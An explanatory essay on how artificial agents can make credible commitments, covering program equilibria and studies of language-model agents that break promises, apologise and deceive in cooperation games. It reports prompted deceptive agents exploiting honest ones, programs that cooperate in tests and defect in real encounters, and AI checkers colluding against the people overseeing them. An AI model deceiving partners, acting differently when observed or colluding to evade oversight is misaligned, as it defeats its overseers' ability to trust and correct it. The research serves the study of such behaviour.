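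Agents can also protect themselves by refusing to play. In *Evolution of cooperation with strangers* (Janssen, 2012), model agents display several symbols, learn which of them indicate a trustworthy partner, and may withdraw from the game. Cooperation evolves even though the agents play only once. They resemble a proposer who refuses to play without a deal, except that they rely on symbols that a cheat could learn to display.

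### What artificial agents could use instead

Clifton notes that AI systems lack the signals that evolution gave people, such as credible displays of anger. A program can produce an angry message or a trembling voice as easily as a calm one, and its designers can change how its displays relate to its actions whenever they like.

Artificial agents will need to convince each other that they are committed in everyday situations. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give the example of a car that wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car may make room only if the first car commits to moving on instead of staying in the lane. The first car could show its intention by steering towards the far lane, but it could still stay once it had the space. Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as possible commitment devices.

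**Track record.** A good record is hard to fake because an agent has to behave well to get one. It also gives the agent something to lose. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, an agent that defects saves 1 in the current round and gives up later cooperation worth 18. If the relationship is about to end, later cooperation is worth less, and the agent may defect despite its good record.

Two cars that meet only once have no history with each other. But thousands of cars may run the same software, and observers could pool their records of these cars. They could then learn more about a new car running that software than they could about a person from his brother's record, but the pooled record becomes less reliable after each software update.

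One agent has to cooperate first for a record of cooperation to begin. *Signaling and Tacit Collusion in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2012) models players who don't know whether their partner is patient enough to cooperate. The longer they go without cooperating, the less likely they are to start, and two patient players may never do so. An agent that waits for evidence of commitment before cooperating can therefore keep its partner from providing any.

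Adding a record of past behaviour to other signals doesn't always help. Duffy and Feltovich (2005) ran an experiment in which players saw a partner's message about its next move and its actual move in the previous round. Some also saw its previous message, which showed whether it had lied. Outcomes improved when the signals all pointed to the same action, but got worse when they conflicted.

*Signalling boosts the evolution of cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Martinez-Vaquero, Santos and Trianni, 2021) models groups of nine in which contributions were productive only if at least five members contributed and conditions were favourable. Players could signal when they thought conditions were favourable, and contribute if enough others had signalled. Groups cooperated more when players could signal than when they could only remember whether the last round had succeeded, even when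 a signal cost 0.3 times as much as a contribution. Groups with both signals and memory cooperated less than those with signals alone, because opportunists evolved that contributed after a failure and took advantage of others after a success.

That result applies to groups with little temptation to cheat. When conditions were right and enough members contributed, each contributor got back about 1.1 times what it put in, so members mainly needed the signals to coordinate. In a donation game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does, so a record would be more useful.

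An agent can pay a deposit that it loses if it defects. Unlike a gift, the deposit is returned if the agent cooperates, so even with a large deposit the agent loses only the use of the money in the meantime. In a one-shot donation game, where a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, a deposit greater than c makes cooperation the better choice for an agent that has already paid it. The deposit must be greater than b to keep out an agent that will defect regardless. With c = 1 and b = 3, these thresholds are 1 and 3.

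A deposit is like compensation paid in advance, so an agent that defects can't avoid paying by disappearing or refusing. Both agents still need to trust whoever holds the money and decides whether one of them defected. That decision is much easier when an agent has promised a charging speed, which a meter can record, than when it has promised to do its best.

An agent can show that it is committed by visibly giving up its other options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In Clifton's version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, each loses 10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve. The other driver then does better to swerve, whatever he thinks of the first driver's character or nerve.

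Both drivers have a reason to throw out their steering wheel before the other does, and if they do it at the same moment they crash. Clifton worries about such commitment races between powerful AI systems, which might rush to bind themselves to carrying out threats. More transparency could help if it let each side detect the other's preparations in time. It could also make matters worse, because throwing out the wheel only helps a driver if the other driver can see it.

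Surrendering an option works differently in the charging game, because the neighbour can take advantage of it. If a robot fitted a cable too thin for fast charging and showed it to its neighbour, the neighbour would still make one more delivery by charging fast, and would no longer risk the first robot doing the same. To be safe, the robot needs a commitment to charge slowly only if its neighbour does. A program can provide that condition if the neighbour is able to inspect it, but a thin cable forces the robot to charge slowly whatever the neighbour does.

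## Can an agent prove its commitment by showing its program?

Suppose each firm now hands a program to the company that operates the power line, instead of setting its robot's charging speed directly. The operator gives each program a copy of the other, runs both, and sets the charging speeds to their outputs. The robots still play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but each program's move can now depend on the other's text. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004.

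### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's code with its own, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies therefore cooperate, and each robot earns b − c, or one delivery. If one firm submits any other program, its opponent's program defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the deviating firm can then earn no more than it would from mutual defection, which is 0 here. Neither firm gains by switching, so the two copies form a program equilibrium. Nobody has to collect compensation, because a firm can't plan to defect without changing its program, and the other program responds to the change by defecting.

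Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so showing programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The exact-copy program is also fragile. If one firm adds a space or rewords a comment, both robots defect, even though the programs still behave the same way. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one agent written in C++ and another in Python, which can never match. Two firms that want to cooperate would have to agree on the exact text in advance.

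### Programs that look for a proof

A more tolerant program bases its choice on what the other program does rather than on how its code is written. FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

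It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each waits for a proof about the other, which is itself waiting, so one might expect both to give up and defect. In fact they cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the argument roughly as follows, where F is the statement "both programs cooperate":

1. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove that if a proof of F exists, then F is true, because each program would find the proof it needs and cooperate.
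2. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if a formal system can prove "if F is provable, then F is true", it can also prove F.
3. A proof of F therefore exists, so both programs find what they are looking for and cooperate.

Step 2 can seem unjustified, because nothing so far has shown that F is true. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then F is true." Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove L and, by checking that proof, can also prove that L is provable. Together these give a proof of F, so F is true by step 1. This shows that if L is provable, then F is true, which is L itself. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it can prove L, and F follows.

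A real program can't search forever, but Andrew Critch showed that FairBots that only look for proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. How high the limit has to be is an open problem, according to Levine.

What a program does when it finds no proof also matters. A more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the argument above shows that two of these programs defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues proved that a FairBot also defects against the trusting program, which cooperates. They checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

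Some pairings that look simple are still unsolved. One of Duclaux and colleagues' programs cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is one particular named program. It would cooperate with FairBot, but to cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove this, which requires proving that the other program's search will fail. Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within FairBot's length limit.

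Duclaux and colleagues also simulated a population with eight programs, including unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and a length-limited FairBot. Every starting mix they tried ended in full cooperation. This result assumes one answer to the open question about proof length, which affects two of the pairings. With the opposite answer, about 96 per cent of the mixes end in full cooperation. In most cases, FairBots ended up alongside unconditional cooperators, which earn just as much once the defectors have gone. The simulations leave out chance. In Han's models, chance lets unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat, and defectors can then invade. A variant of FairBot called PrudentBot might prevent this, since it defects against unconditional cooperators, as Han's second recogniser does.

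### Programs that run each other

Instead of proving what the other program will do, a program can run it and see. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, here called η. Otherwise it runs the other program against itself and copies the result. (Oesterheld writes ε for η.)

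When two such programs play each other, each level of simulation has a chance η of being the last. The last one returns "cooperate", and each level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate. With η = 0.1, a program runs nine nested simulations on average, and it runs more than 50 in only about 0.5 per cent of cases.

Now suppose that the other program cooperates with probability x. The simulating program cooperates with probability η + (1 − η)x, so the other firm earns

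$$b\,[\eta+(1-\eta)x]-cx$$

For the charging robots, with η = 0.1, this is 0.2 + 0.8x. A firm whose program always defects earns 0.2, and one whose program always cooperates earns 1. Cooperating is the best reply as long as η is no greater than 1 − c/b, which is one half for the robots. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two thirds for a game equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, which agrees with this formula. A smaller η gives defectors less but makes the simulations take longer, with an average of 99 levels at η = 0.01.

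Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round. He proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, so two firms can cooperate without choosing the same method. The exact-copy program defects against both Oesterheld's program and FairBot.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. At η = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes the number of levels of simulation, and each simulated program receives a shortened version, so all the branches stop together. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can.

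### When an intention might leak

Most agents never see each other's complete program, but they may still reveal some of what they intend to do. Halpern and Pass (2013) call such agents translucent in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain, and being sued is very expensive. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak in time for the other firm to respond. If the chance of a leak times the loss from being sued exceeds the gain from suing, neither firm sues.

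Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to the donation game. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and believes that the other player will cooperate with probability p. If it switches to defection, the other notices with probability q and defects too. The player expects pb − c from cooperating and (1 − q)pb from switching, so it should cooperate if

$$q\,p\,b>c$$

If a robot is certain that its neighbour means to cooperate, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent. If it is 80 per cent sure, the chance has to exceed 62.5 per cent, and if it is less than 50 per cent sure, even certain detection isn't enough.

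When p = 1, the condition becomes q > c/b. For the simulating program, which responds to defection with probability 1 − η, it is 1 − η > c/b, and for repeated games, as before, it is w > c/b. In each case, cooperation is the better choice if the probability that the other player will respond to a defection is greater than c/b.

In Capraro and Halpern's model, only the player's belief about q matters. They suggest that people cooperate in anonymous experiments because they are used to others detecting their intentions in daily life. A robot's designer has no such habit. If the robot's plans never leak, q is 0, and the designer probably knows it.

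The leaked information must also reveal the player's action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change their move without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs therefore proves little if the real encounter looks different from the tests, because the program can cooperate in the tests and defect in the real encounter.

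They also repeated their simulations with programs that received only partial information about which of the eight programs they faced. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced a program it would cooperate with under complete information. When the required confidence was 80 per cent and the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When it removed 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When programs required certainty, only complete information was enough. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of eight programs, but a small change in what agents can see may have a large effect on whether they cooperate.

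### Is this the program that will run?

All these results assume that the program on display determines the move. At the power line, the operator guarantees this by running both programs itself. Without an operator, a firm could show one program and run another. Clifton's research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation describes two robots that read each other's code and then press a button each. Even if the code on display is running, nothing ensures that the robot presses the button the code selects.

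Several technologies could narrow this gap:

| Remedy | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware: a chip signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded | This program is running on this chip, provided that the chip and its maker are trustworthy | Whether the chip controls the robot, and whether the firm can override it |
| Escrow or a smart contract (a program that many computers run jointly, so that no single party can alter it) | The deposit exists, and the stated rule decides who receives it | Whether the report of what the robot did is true |
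| Zero-knowledge proof: the firm proves a statement about its program without revealing the program | The announced move is the output of a program that the firm fixed earlier | Whether the robot carries out the move, and anything about the program that the firm hasn't proved |

The remedies work best when the move is digital. If cooperating means transferring money, a smart contract can hold both payments and release them together, so the program's output is the action. For a physical move such as charging, Clifton's agenda suggests looking at physical zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about an object without revealing anything else about it, but treats the problem as open.

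A firm can also replace its program after the inspection. The neighbour therefore needs evidence of which program is running when the firm acts, or a penalty large enough to make replacement unprofitable.

### Why publishing weights isn't enough

The programs discussed so far are a few lines long. A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training produces, often billions of them. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and run the model, but no line in the file reads "cooperate if the other cooperates". Levine notes that even the engineers who build such systems can often follow their reasoning only by reading the text the models produce as they work. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, which would rule out FairBot's method.

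Comparing weights is easy, but a match doesn't show that two agents will act alike. Two firms can run the same model, with one instructing it to keep its deals and the other instructing it to maximise profit. The relevant program is the model together with its instructions, tools and everything it has read so far.

Simulation is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. Another agent with the weights and the complete input could run the model many times and count how often it cooperates. But the result holds only for that input, and if the model can distinguish the simulation from the real encounter, it can act differently in each. Researchers can also look for a model's intentions in its internal activity, but this gives evidence about a commitment, not a guarantee.

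An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by handing the decision to a simpler program. A language model could write a ten-line program, show it to the other side and let the program make the move. The other side then only has to understand those ten lines to understand the commitment, even if it can't interpret the model that wrote them.

### Language models as readers and authors of programs

Before language models, reading unfamiliar code was too hard for most programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The three highest-ranked programs did not use the code and played at random.

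Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do better. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a given strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. They removed the comments and, in the hardest version, also replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time with the original names and 84 per cent with the meaningless ones. Models did worse on strategies that use chance.

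This is a narrow test of reading, since a model could answer correctly without telling tit-for-tat from AllC. The library's programs also weren't written to trick a reader. A firm that wanted to cheat could search for a program that the neighbour's model misreads, and even a model that reads ordinary code correctly 88 per cent of the time might fail on that program.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other over ten stages. In each stage, each copy saw the other's program from the previous stage, then wrote its own for a ten-round match. Some copies had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

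The programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, relying instead on earlier moves in the match. Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation without seeing any code, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading code produces cooperation that would otherwise be missing. A one-shot game would be a better test. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to model evolution, both the cooperative and the deceptive agents could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

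Glass described nine strategies in ordinary English instead of code and had Claude Opus 4.6 play each one against every other. The model read the other player's strategy, then decided whether the player whose turn it was would share a sum equally or keep it all. Since each strategy took both roles, this amounts to a donation game in which b is about five times c, a ratio that favours cooperation. The winner was "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last.

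Two other models judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with Claude on 79 and 78 of them. They disagreed on borderline cases, such as whether one strategy's conditions counted as reciprocity. But these nine texts were short and honest, and the judge also carried out each strategy, so no player could show one text and follow another.

When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text. Löb's theorem settles the matter for FairBot, but here the judge chose sharing without such a proof. Glass attributes this choice to the judge's disposition rather than the strategy. A firm that relied on a text like Mirror's would therefore also depend on how a particular model resolves the ambiguity.

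### Threats and collusion

An agent can make a threat believable by showing its program, just as it can with a promise. In a one-shot encounter, a threat to do something that would also hurt the threatener is normally hard to believe, because once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by carrying it out. If the target can see that the program will carry out the threat regardless, that reason for doubt disappears.

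Showing programs can also support very unequal deals. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. In the charging game, that minimum is 0. Suppose the first firm's program charges slowly only 60 per cent of the time if the second firm's program always charges slowly, and charges fast if the second firm submits any other program. If the second firm accepts these terms, the first earns 1.4 deliveries on average and the second 0.2. The second firm would get nothing by submitting any other program, so accepting 0.2 is its best reply.

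The second firm could respond by showing a program that rejects unequal deals, which could start a commitment race like the one in Chicken. To keep both sides from having to carry out their threats, Clifton's agenda proposes that each side commit to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split. Both sides would calculate that split by the same bargaining rule. The proposal fails if they use different rules or estimate the payoffs differently.

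Transparency between agents may also harm outsiders. Developers sometimes use one AI system to check another's work, and both systems might do better by their own standards if neither reported the other. Duclaux and colleagues model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means collusion against the people in charge. They suggest that designers of such systems should control how much each system can learn about the other.

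## How well can the promises of language-model agents be read?

Language-model agents rarely show each other their programs. They make nonbinding promises in ordinary language, so a partner has to judge from other evidence whether an agent will keep its word.

Older AI systems raised the same problem. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no rule makes them keep their agreements. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, built artificial players that could agree on contracts about their joint plans. These players did better than ones that couldn't make contracts, but they were vulnerable to any player that broke its contracts. Breaking a contract brought far less advantage when the other players were inclined to punish it.

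### Promises the models did not write

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in six one-shot games with three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2 per cent.

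The study also worked out who would gain from each broken promise if everyone else kept theirs. When a model could benefit itself without harming the group by breaking its promise, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time. When it could benefit only at the group's expense, it did so 38.4 per cent of the time. It broke its promise in a way that helped the group but not itself in 27.7 per cent of the cases that allowed this, and in a way that helped nobody in 19.3 per cent.

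The overall figure of 56.6 per cent is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the study tested every combination of announcements, including ones that no sensible player would make. In one game, three fishermen get nothing if they catch more than nine fish between them. Suppose they have announced catches of 2, 4 and 4. A model that catches one fish instead of the two it announced brings the total down to nine and saves the lake, but the study counts this as a lie.

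A player that ignored its announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two options, and five times out of six in the three games with six options. That averages 66.7 per cent, the same as GPT-5-mini's rate. As a group, the models broke their announcements only somewhat less often than such a player would.

Breaking a promise without considering it is different from deceiving. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found no mention of the announcement in about half of them. For GPT-5-mini the share was 83 per cent. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so the omission doesn't prove that a model had overlooked its promise. But the models hadn't chosen these promises and may have had little reason to treat them as their own.

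### Plans written before the promise

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down a plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model.

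| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (splitting the bill rewards expensive orders) | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar (going out is fun only if few others go) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons (the fishing game) | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (everyone loses unless someone volunteers) | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
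| Public Goods (contributions grow but everyone shares them) | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

A partner can't rely on a model's general reputation for honesty, because the same model may keep its promises in one game and break almost all of them in another.

In the conditions with the most broken promises, the agent's private plan already described its eventual move more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, with only 4.5 per cent of its broken promises planned in advance. The final prompt reminded each agent of its plan, which may have strengthened the link between plan and move. The models also wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not reflect how the models actually reached their decisions, a limitation acknowledged in the study.

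Breaking a promise did not always harm the other agents. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 each per round, almost the 3 that everyone gets when all order cheaply. Agents could also keep their promises without cooperating. After the first round, Claude stopped promising to order the cheap dish but kept ordering the expensive one. Its rate of broken promises fell from 100 per cent in the first round to 6 per cent in the second, while its payoff stayed at about 2, the amount everyone gets when all order the expensive dish.

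Mixing models produced lasting inequality in earnings. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as binding while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding, so Llama orders the cheap meal, expecting the others to do the same.

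The reported figures make it doubtful that Llama lost because it trusted the other agents' announcements. The payoffs imply that the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish, while Llama ordered the cheap one about 31 per cent of the time among GPT-5.2 agents and 52 per cent among Claude agents. Yet GPT-5.2 broke its announcements in 79 per cent of cases and Claude in only 14, so GPT-5.2 falsely promised cheap orders far more often. If Llama had trusted announcements, it should have ordered the cheap dish more often among the GPT-5.2 agents. It also ordered the cheap dish among copies of itself that had all announced the expensive one. Something other than trust in announcements probably caused its losses.

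### What follows an apology

An agent that has broken its word can apologise, which usually implies a promise to do better. In the evolutionary models, apologies sustain cooperation only if they reduce the apologiser's payoff by enough. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether apologies by language models predict the next move in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They told two copies of a model how the previous round had supposedly ended. Each copy could then apologise in up to 30 words, and each saw the other's message before choosing its next move.

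The first two columns of figures below cover agents that defected against a cooperator and then apologised. The last two come from a separate experiment, in which an apologising agent could also offer compensation by taking over some of the other agent's penalty points. They show how often an apologising agent made this offer after defecting against a cooperator, and what happened next.

| Model | Apologiser cooperates next | Other agent cooperates next | Compensation offered | Both cooperate after compensation |
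|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

A partner who receives an apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini can expect cooperation, but the apology may add little information. Both models apologised after almost every defection, so there are hardly any cases without an apology for comparison. Claude's apologies were more informative, since it cooperated 73 per cent of the time after apologising and 41 per cent when it had not. Mistral's apologies could predict less cooperation. After both agents had defected, it cooperated 49 per cent of the time if it apologised and 94 per cent if it didn't.

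The reasons agents gave for apologising were no more reliable. After an agent had defected against a cooperator and apologised, saying it wanted to repair trust, both agents cooperated next in about 74 per cent of cases for Claude and 23 per cent for Mistral.

Adding compensation to an apology didn't guarantee cooperation either. Both Claude agents cooperated after 3 of 14 apologies with compensation, compared with 9 of 16 without it. However, the transfer only changed the penalties the agents saw for the previous round. It didn't count toward any later payoff, and the experiment ended after the next move, so the sender gave up nothing of value. The result therefore provides little evidence about apologies in which the sender does.

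Some apparent lies look more like confusion. The prompt called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B". After a round of mutual cooperation, one Claude agent proposed "cooperating with mutual OptionA", and both agents then defected by choosing Option A, as it had literally proposed. In all 30 cases in the compensation experiment where Mistral had been the victim of a defection, it apologised, wrote about rebuilding trust, recommended Option A and then chose it. Its partner could have predicted every one of these moves from the option it named, even though its friendly tone suggested cooperation.

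### How much a message reveals

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined messages, private reasoning and internal activity in the same agents. The agents were copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They played 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The execution error was α = 0.1, so an agent could break a promise by accident.

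Each agent had one of three personas. Neutral agents had no particular character. Benevolent agents were prompted to value the other player's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive, but to defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents were prompted to put their own payoff first and consider misleading the other player. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In games with messages, an agent chose its move and then wrote one sentence, which the other agent read before choosing its next move.

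The researchers measured how much a message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next move when the last observed moves were already known. A benevolent agent's message carried 0.50 bits of information, a neutral agent's 0.49 and a deceptive agent's 0.02. If the move would otherwise be a coin toss, 0.50 bits is equivalent to a message that is right 89 per cent of the time, and 0.02 bits to one that is right about 58 per cent of the time.

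Benevolent agents never deliberately broke a promise to cooperate, neutral agents broke 1.1 per cent of their promises, and deceptive agents broke 84 per cent. Deceptive agents promised to cooperate in 89 per cent of the rounds where they chose to defect and 75 per cent of those where they chose to cooperate. These figures imply that they defected about 66 per cent of the time when they made no promise, compared with 84 per cent when they did, so their promises were a weak sign of defection.

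Between honest agents, messages helped repair cooperation. After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation with probability 0.22 when they could send messages and 0.09 when they couldn't. In one game without messages, a neutral agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then kept retaliating at different times, as two tit-for-tat players do after a mistake, until they settled into permanent defection. In a game with messages, two neutral agents defected together in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate again, and both cooperated in round 18.

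Messages may also help by making agents more consistent, since an agent that alternates between moves for no strategic reason is hard to cooperate with, whatever its intentions. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four other small models in four games. Without messages, agents changed their move between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time, and two of the models mostly alternated between their two options. When agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each round, the rate fell to 18.9 per cent and average payoffs rose.

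### Reading the intention inside the model

Execution errors let a deceptive agent claim that a deliberate defection was an accident. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell deliberate defections from accidental ones. They used 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate but its move came out as defection. The agent had chosen to defect in 1,236 of these rounds, and in the other 25 it had chosen to cooperate but an error reversed the move.

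The scores below are for classifiers that used different evidence. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen planned betrayal above a randomly chosen accident. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Evidence | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 1.00 | not given |
| Persona, moves so far and round number | 0.76 | 0.67–0.89 |
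| Text of the message | 0.65 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Private reasoning | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. The researchers took them from layer 32 of the model's 48 and trained a probe like those of Sobotka and colleagues to separate the two cases.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers recorded the activations just as the agent declared its move. In a planned betrayal the agent declared "Defect", and in an accident it declared "Cooperate" before the game reversed the move. The probe therefore only had to detect which of two words the model was producing. Anyone able to record the activations could have read that word in the output and scored just as well. (The study lists the agent's "decided action" among the facts given to the second classifier. This must mean the move after any error, since the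 declared move would have given that classifier a perfect score too.)

The probe may therefore have detected defection rather than deceit. A better test would compare concealed defections with admitted ones. Neutral agents admitted some of their defections, and one announced that it was defecting but hoped to cooperate later. Researchers could also record the activations before the agent has finished reasoning, to see whether a probe can predict a choice rather than detect one already made.

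Twenty-five accidents is also a small sample. The researchers repeatedly trained the classifiers on four fifths of the games and tested them on the rest, so each test contained about five accidents. As a check, they retrained the probe on shuffled labels. Its AUC fell to 0.39, well below the 0.5 or so expected by chance, which suggests how noisy results from such small samples are.

The shortage of accidents also weakens the finding that private reasoning reveals nothing, because the classifier had few to learn from. It also counted only words and pairs of words. In *When Agents Lie*, private text usually did reveal the coming betrayal, but Shi and colleagues had explicitly asked each agent for its intended move and planned announcement.

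All the evidence on activations comes from one small model whose prompt invited it to deceive. A model that begins to deceive without such a prompt might represent its intention differently. A probe also shows only that the activations contain information, not that the model uses it.

Lorè and colleagues tested directly whether a pattern in the activations affects behaviour in two of their models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The pattern distinguished decisions made after messages about mutual benefit from those made after self-interested messages. When they removed it during play, the agents changed their moves more often, so it was affecting behaviour. But the pattern concerned the content of messages, not an intention to break a promise. Tirapongprasert and colleagues name causal tests of this kind as a next step for their own work.

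### Why messages help honest agents in one game and a deceiver in another

The researchers then asked which personas would spread if agents copied whoever earned the most. The next table shows the average payoff per round of the persona on the left against each opponent in the two-player game with messages.

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
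| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn the most against every type of opponent and deceptive agents earn the least, so the replicator equation leads to a population of benevolent agents. Since the payoffs come from only 15 games per pairing, the researchers resampled the games 2,000 times. With messages, a benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of the samples. Without messages, a benevolent population was stable in 21 per cent, a neutral one in 86 per cent and a deceptive one in 26 per cent.

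With messages, benevolent agents cooperated in only about a third of rounds, and their play resembled a strict form of tit-for-tat, so they did not win by being generous. Against neutral opponents, they earned just 0.01 more than neutral agents did. In a fully benevolent population each agent earned 1.90, compared with 2.33 in a neutral one. Messages thus helped the honest agents drive out the deceivers, but evolution did not favour the population that cooperated best.

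In the public goods game, four agents share an apple supply, and each chooses every round to harvest or to clean. Harvesters divide the apples equally, while cleaners get nothing. Pollution grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so an average of two agents must clean each round to keep pollution from growing. The supply shrinks once pollution passes a threshold. The table shows the average payoff per round when one deceptive agent joins three honest ones.

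| Group | Deceiver, no messages | Each honest agent, no messages | Deceiver, with messages | Each honest agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With three benevolent agents | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| With three neutral agents | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |

The deceiver's lead more than tripled when the agents could send messages. In 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, it had promised to clean. The honest agents cleaned in 71 to 78 per cent of rounds, up from 62 or 63 per cent without messages. Their extra work increased the total harvest, but the deceiver's share grew by more than the total did, so the honest agents ended up with less.

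In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an honest agent can stop cooperating only with the liar, who then earns little. In the public goods game, an honest agent that stops cleaning hurts everyone who harvests, including itself and the other honest agents.

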